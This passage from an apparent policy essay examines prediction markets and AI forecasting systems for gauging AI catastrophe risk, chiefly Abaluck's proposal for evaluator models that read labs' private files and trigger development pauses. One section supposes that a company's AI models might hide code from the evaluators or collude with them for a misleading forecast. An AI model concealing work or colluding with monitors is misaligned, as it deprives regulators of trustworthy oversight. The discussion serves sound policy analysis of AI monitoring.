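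Companies can also respond to employee betting by telling fewer employees what they are doing. The Center for AI Safety's director objected to the Manifold market partly because a rushed announcement would have left the public worse informed overall. The harm could be greater at an AI company. If managers told 50 people instead of 500 about a new model to keep its release date secret, fewer people could notice that something was wrong with it. Insiders might also change an event to win a bet, for instance by delaying a release.

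Hanson's argument is strongest for information that a company has a selfish reason to hide and the public has a strong reason to want, such as evidence that a model is dangerous. The suspected bets on OpenAI concerned product launches and Altman's job. Learning two days early that GPT-5.2 was coming was worth money to four account holders but of little use to the public.

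## Two 2026 proposals for AI companies: funded markets and automated odds-setters

Public exchanges draw little betting on AI disasters, and AI companies have published no results from internal markets on the subject. Two 2026 proposals address this gap. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, by the economists Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026), proposes that AI companies and donors fund markets that traders would otherwise ignore. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, by the economist Abaluck (2026), proposes that AI models read the companies' private files and estimate the odds of disaster, and that a high enough estimate trigger a pause in development.

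### Paying people to trade

Fradkin and colleagues are mainly concerned with jobs. Students choosing degrees and governments choosing which retraining to fund need to know which occupations will shrink, but few experts have a strong incentive to work this out in detail. The researchers propose contracts on employment and wages in individual occupations one, two and five years ahead, settled using the yearly figures that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for about 830 occupations. They also want contracts on what AI can do, such as its score on a named benchmark.

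Such markets barely exist, partly because traders avoid exchanges where nobody else is trading. Long waits for a payout also deter traders, since their money could be earning interest elsewhere. Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 1% chance of happening within three years, but the price is 10%. A bet against the event costs 90 cents and returns 99 cents on average, a gain of 10%. The same money in a savings account paying 4% a year would gain 12.5% over the three years, so nobody has a reason to correct the price. An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' stakes.

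A sponsor can get trading started by putting its own money behind offers to buy and sell, but it may lose money to better-informed traders. Fradkin and colleagues prefer a method Polymarket already offers, in which the sponsor deposits a sum to reward people who post offers near the current price. The traders who set the price still risk their own money.

Nobody knows how much sponsorship this would take. Metaculus offers $35,000 in prizes for its tournament on AI and jobs, according to an employee's comment on the proposal. In *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, a forecaster from the group Sentinel raises the possibility of providing $1 million of liquidity (money backing offers to trade) for each of 100 questions about AI, but doubts that this is the most efficient way to spend $100 million.

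Even a $1 million subsidy would pay an insider little for information about a rare disaster. Suppose a sponsor funds an automated market maker that opens at 1% and can lose at most $1 million. An insider who believes the chance is 3% would pay about $4,400 to move the price there. By her estimate, she would have a 97% chance of losing that money and an expected gain of about $2,900. On a public exchange, she would also breach her employer's confidence.

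The sponsors might be among the best-informed traders. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* raises the possibility that such markets would further concentrate wealth in AI companies, which have more information and better AI for trading. Sponsors also choose which questions to fund, so a company could pay for markets on jobs and release dates but not on accidents.

Fradkin and colleagues set four tests for a workable contract. Anyone must be able to check the outcome, the data must keep being published in the same form, no trader should be able to shift the result, and enough people must want to trade. A contract on employment in a large occupation passes the first three. One on a security incident at a single AI company does badly on all four, because the outcome depends on what the company discloses, an engineer could cause an incident, and few outsiders know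 enough to bet.

### Requiring employees to trade

Abaluck suggests in one sentence that AI companies could also run internal markets, give employees seed money and require them to trade with it. This would address the shortage of trades that HP's small markets had.

Requiring everyone to trade would also help worried employees avoid attention. In a voluntary market, colleagues may notice that an engineer who complained about a flaw has just joined. Her joining would reveal nothing if trading were mandatory, though colleagues might still guess which bets are hers.

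The drawback is that many trades come from people who know nothing about the question. On an order book, those trades can help by giving informed people someone to profit from, as at HP. With an automated market maker, every uninformed trade moves the published price, and someone has to spend tokens moving it back. If 200 employees must trade and only three understand the question, the closing price may depend mostly on which of the other 197 traded last. A company could reduce this problem by letting people choose which questions to spend their money on.

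### AI models as odds-setters

Abaluck's main proposal would use designated odds-setters instead of traders. A government agency or outside body would build several of these "evaluators", which are forecasting systems based on AI models from different makers. Each would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. The evaluators would independently estimate the chance of named disasters within one, three, six and twelve months if a company carried on as planned.

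Many proposals for regulating AI call for action once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. Abaluck argues that these tests may measure the wrong ability or reveal the danger too late. Forecasts could give an earlier warning, and AI models could update them far more often than a panel of people could. The models could also forecast on questions that would never attract enough traders.

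If Anthropic's Claude could see all of OpenAI's code, for example, Anthropic might be able to copy it. Abaluck would therefore run the evaluators inside secure systems with no outgoing network connection and release only their probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. Anyone who saw only the probabilities would not learn what to fix.

Abaluck wants every question worded as precisely as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi, and gives an example about a future OpenAI model.

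| Part of the question | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives outside developers general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Place | Anywhere in the world |
| Model's role | Access to GPT-7 was a necessary or substantial cause |

It would be hard to establish whether a chatbot's advice made a substantial difference to an attack, and investigators might spend years trying. Fradkin and colleagues reject contracts that depend on whether AI "caused" something, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI.

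The condition can also make skipping the extra safeguards look safer than it is. Suppose OpenAI's safety tests are equally likely to go well or badly, and the model's risk is 0.1% if they go well and 5% if they go badly. If OpenAI would skip the safeguards only after good results, the correct answer to the question is 0.1%. A regulator might conclude that the safeguards are unnecessary, although skipping them regardless of the results would carry an average risk of about 2.6%. Abaluck accepts that regulators would ideally know how each possible action would change the risk, but expects such forecasts to depend heavily on the details of the action.

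### When the forecasts would stop a company's work

Abaluck suggests the forecasts would most naturally be used to trigger a pause. Once the estimated risk passed a threshold, the company would have to stop developing more advanced models while people audited it. It could resume only after the evaluators' estimate of the risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period, so it would know from the start what would end the pause.

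Abaluck leaves the threshold for later work, saying only that a chance above 10% of human extinction within a year would require immediate action and that much smaller risks might also justify a shutdown. The threshold would have to depend on the time horizon. A steady risk of 10% a year is only about 0.9% a month, so a regulator using one-month forecasts would need evaluators who can tell a 0.3% risk from a 0.9% risk.

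A regulator tracking several disasters would also need a rule for combining their probabilities, and Abaluck mentions using the largest as one possibility. Under that rule, ten independent risks of 2% each would produce a combined figure of 2%, although the chance of at least one disaster is about 18%.

A pause would also make it impossible to score the forecast that triggered it. If the evaluators put the risk of disaster at 15%, the regulator halted the work and no disaster followed, nobody could tell whether the pause had prevented a disaster or the evaluators had exaggerated the risk. Only forecasts low enough for work to continue could be scored.

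### Hiding evidence from the evaluators

A company that feared a pause would have a reason to hide evidence. Abaluck proposes large fines, loss of permission to train or release advanced models, and criminal charges for deliberate concealment, along with regular audits to check that the evaluators see everything.

These measures would do little when an engineer mentions a flaw over lunch instead of writing it down. Employees who know that a regulator's software reads their notes may also write less or choose their words more carefully. Someone who wants a model released could fill the files with reassuring analysis, which costs less than pushing down the price on an exchange.

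A company's AI models might also conceal code. Abaluck doubts that anyone could entirely prevent this, and suggests that the evaluators allow for it in their forecasts. The models might also collude with the evaluators, for instance by offering something in return for a misleading forecast. Abaluck would use evaluators from several makers, keep the companies from learning which ones, and impose harsh penalties if monitors detected any communication between the two sides. Keeping the choice secret would be difficult, because only a few companies make the strongest models.

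### Small rewards for honesty about small risks

Rare disasters cause trouble for both proposals, starting with the rewards for accuracy. Suppose an engineer believes that a disaster has a 3% chance of happening but reports 1%. Her expected Brier score worsens by the square of the gap, which is 0.0004. Under the logarithmic score, her expected loss is:

0.03 · ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 · ln(0.97/0.99) = 0.013

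That is about 33 times as much, but still small. The table shows how the penalty for understating a risk by a factor of three changes as the risk gets smaller.

| Belief | Report | Expected loss, Brier score | Expected loss, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 3% | 1% | 0.0004 | 0.013 |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.000004 | 0.0013 |

If a disaster would cost $10 billion, the difference between a 1% and a 3% chance of it is $200 million in expected losses. Suppose the company pays an engineer $100 minus $100 times her score, and she reports 1% when she believes 3%. Her false report would cost her 4 cents on average under the Brier score and $1.32 under the logarithmic score.

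Career pressure can easily outweigh such amounts. Suppose her manager has said 1%, and she loses standing worth 50 cents for each percentage point she reports above that, as in the first section's example. Her best report is 1% under the Brier payment and about 2% under the logarithmic payment, so with the logarithmic payment she still expresses half of her disagreement.

AI evaluators have no careers to protect, but people will choose and adjust them by their scores. On ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, Abaluck found that GPT-4.1 had a Brier score about 0.015 better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. That gap is nearly 40 times the penalty for rating a 3% risk as 1%. A regulator who picked evaluators by their Brier scores could therefore choose one that badly understates rare dangers.

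### Winnings that lose their value

Exchanges have a further problem, because a bet on a catastrophe pays out when money may be worth much less. Let q be a trader's probability of the disaster, and let w be the value of a dollar after it, compared with a dollar if it doesn't happen. The highest price she will pay for a contract that pays $1 is:

qw / (qw + 1 − q)

If she believes the chance is 10% and expects a dollar to be worth a tenth as much afterwards, she will pay at most 1.1 cents. If she expects it to be worthless, she will pay nothing, however worried she is. People who bet against extinction have nothing to lose. A reader's comment on *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* quotes someone who called such bets "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead".

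Observers could correct the price if they knew w, but each trader may assume a different value. A price of 1.1% could come from people who think the chance is 1.1% and expect money to hold its value, or from people who think the chance is 10% and expect money to lose most of its value. Prices can also be too high. Fradkin and colleagues note that traders who use a market as insurance can bias its price. A business that put the chance of a disaster at 10% and expected to need cash twice as badly afterward would accept a price of up to 18%.

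This distortion should be small for a cyberattack that costs $1 billion, since most traders could still spend their winnings normally. It is worst for extinction, where a market price would be nearly useless. Abaluck's evaluators avoid the problem because nobody has to pay them in the future for a correct forecast today.

### Learning from smaller events

Disasters are too rare for anyone to build a track record by forecasting them, so Abaluck would test the evaluators on more frequent events. One test is whether access to private files lets them beat public forecasts of release dates, unreleased models' benchmark scores, and company valuations after a release. Other questions are more closely related to the danger, such as how much a model can speed up the training of another model, how well it solves laboratory problems in biology, and whether, on a fixed budget, it can persuade people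 to take costly actions. Abaluck also wants to know whether the evaluators can beat superforecasters or prediction markets on the same questions.

These tests would weed out poor forecasters. How well they measure skill at forecasting disasters depends partly on whether the smaller event is a step towards the larger one. A disastrous breach requires a breach, and then something that turns it into a disaster. Suppose an evaluator has forecast hundreds of breaches well, and gives a company a 10% chance of one. If it assumes 1 breach in 100 becomes a disaster, it will report a disaster risk of 0.1%. If the true rate is 1 in 10, the risk is 1%, and its record on breaches would not reveal the mistake. Success at forecasting release dates is even weaker evidence, because an evaluator can predict them by reading a project schedule.

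The smaller events should also be about as unlikely as the disaster, because an evaluator that is well calibrated on 50% events may still confuse 1% with 3%. Across 300 questions, a 1% risk would produce three events on average and a 3% risk nine. Even then, an observer choosing between the two rates would be wrong about one time in ten. A company that asked 20 questions a year would need 15 years to reach 300. A regulator could ask 50 at each of six companies in one year, although the answers might not be independent if the companies used similar safeguards.

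A long record of smaller events can still mislead people who misinterpret them. NASA's managers came to treat eroded seals as normal, although the near-misses before Challenger were evidence of a much higher risk. An evaluator should state in advance how many near-misses it expects for each disaster, so that a run of them can change its estimate. That ratio may also change as AI models gain new abilities. A company also has less reason to hide a release date from evaluators than to hide evidence that could halt its work, so their record on release dates may overstate how well they judge risk.

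### How good AI forecasters have become

When Abaluck wrote the proposal in June 2026, the best AI models appeared to forecast about as well as the median member of the public, and worse than superforecasters. The evaluators would therefore need regular superforecaster predictions alongside their own until their forecasts were as good. Newer results suggest AI models may already have caught up on public questions.

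In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the change in questions, and it warns that this adjustment gets less reliable over time.

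Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters had worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams do better. It also questions whether AI systems are forecasting or copying market prices. On some ForecastBench questions the models have access to a market's price, and in one earlier analysis GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point about copying matters for confidential risks, which usually have no market price to copy.

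Metaculus uses up-to-date human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. A negative score means the professionals were ahead.

| Season | AI team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
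| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result was a statistical tie (p = 0.935), but results varied so much between questions that the test could have missed a modest advantage for either side. The professionals still took the top four places in Wilson's individual ranking. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, also sees progress. A year after arguing that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, de Neufville now thinks it is close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

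The Metaculus results also suggest a risk in Abaluck's defence against collusion. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. A regulator who added weaker evaluators for variety could make the official estimate less accurate.

No one appears to have published a test of AI forecasters with access to an AI company's code and notes. Private evidence might give them a large advantage over outsiders, or they might handle it badly without news reports and market prices to guide them. Abaluck also proposes that the evaluators consider public prices. In the Manifold experiment, a bet of at most $2 moved a price for weeks, so someone might cheaply influence the official estimate by betting on a thinly traded public question.

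### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House reached an agreement with six companies in September 2026 that could host such a system. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to monitor their models, bring in outside evaluators and have an independent board committee review the results. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors and form internal monitoring teams by the end of the month, but they set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

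An auditor could run evaluators on a company's secure systems and give the forecasts to the board committee. But the accord does not appear to require companies to open their research notes to auditors, or to let anyone order a pause. Abaluck thinks companies could pilot the system, but that a government agency or its contractor should eventually run it, because companies wouldn't bear all the harm from a disaster.

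Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define independent auditors' qualifications or say how they should handle conflicts of interest, such as reviewing controls they helped to design. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a second auditor similarly argues that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both work for firms that could gain from stricter rules, but the concern is reasonable, because an auditor whose evaluators reported a 12% chance of disaster could halt a client's work and might lose the client.

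Auditors could more easily run forecasting pools for companies' staff. Employees would send their probabilities to the auditor, so managers could not look up individual answers. Auditors would still have to withhold results for very small teams. The six companies' auditors could ask the same questions, allowing the kind of comparison METR wanted from its staff surveys.
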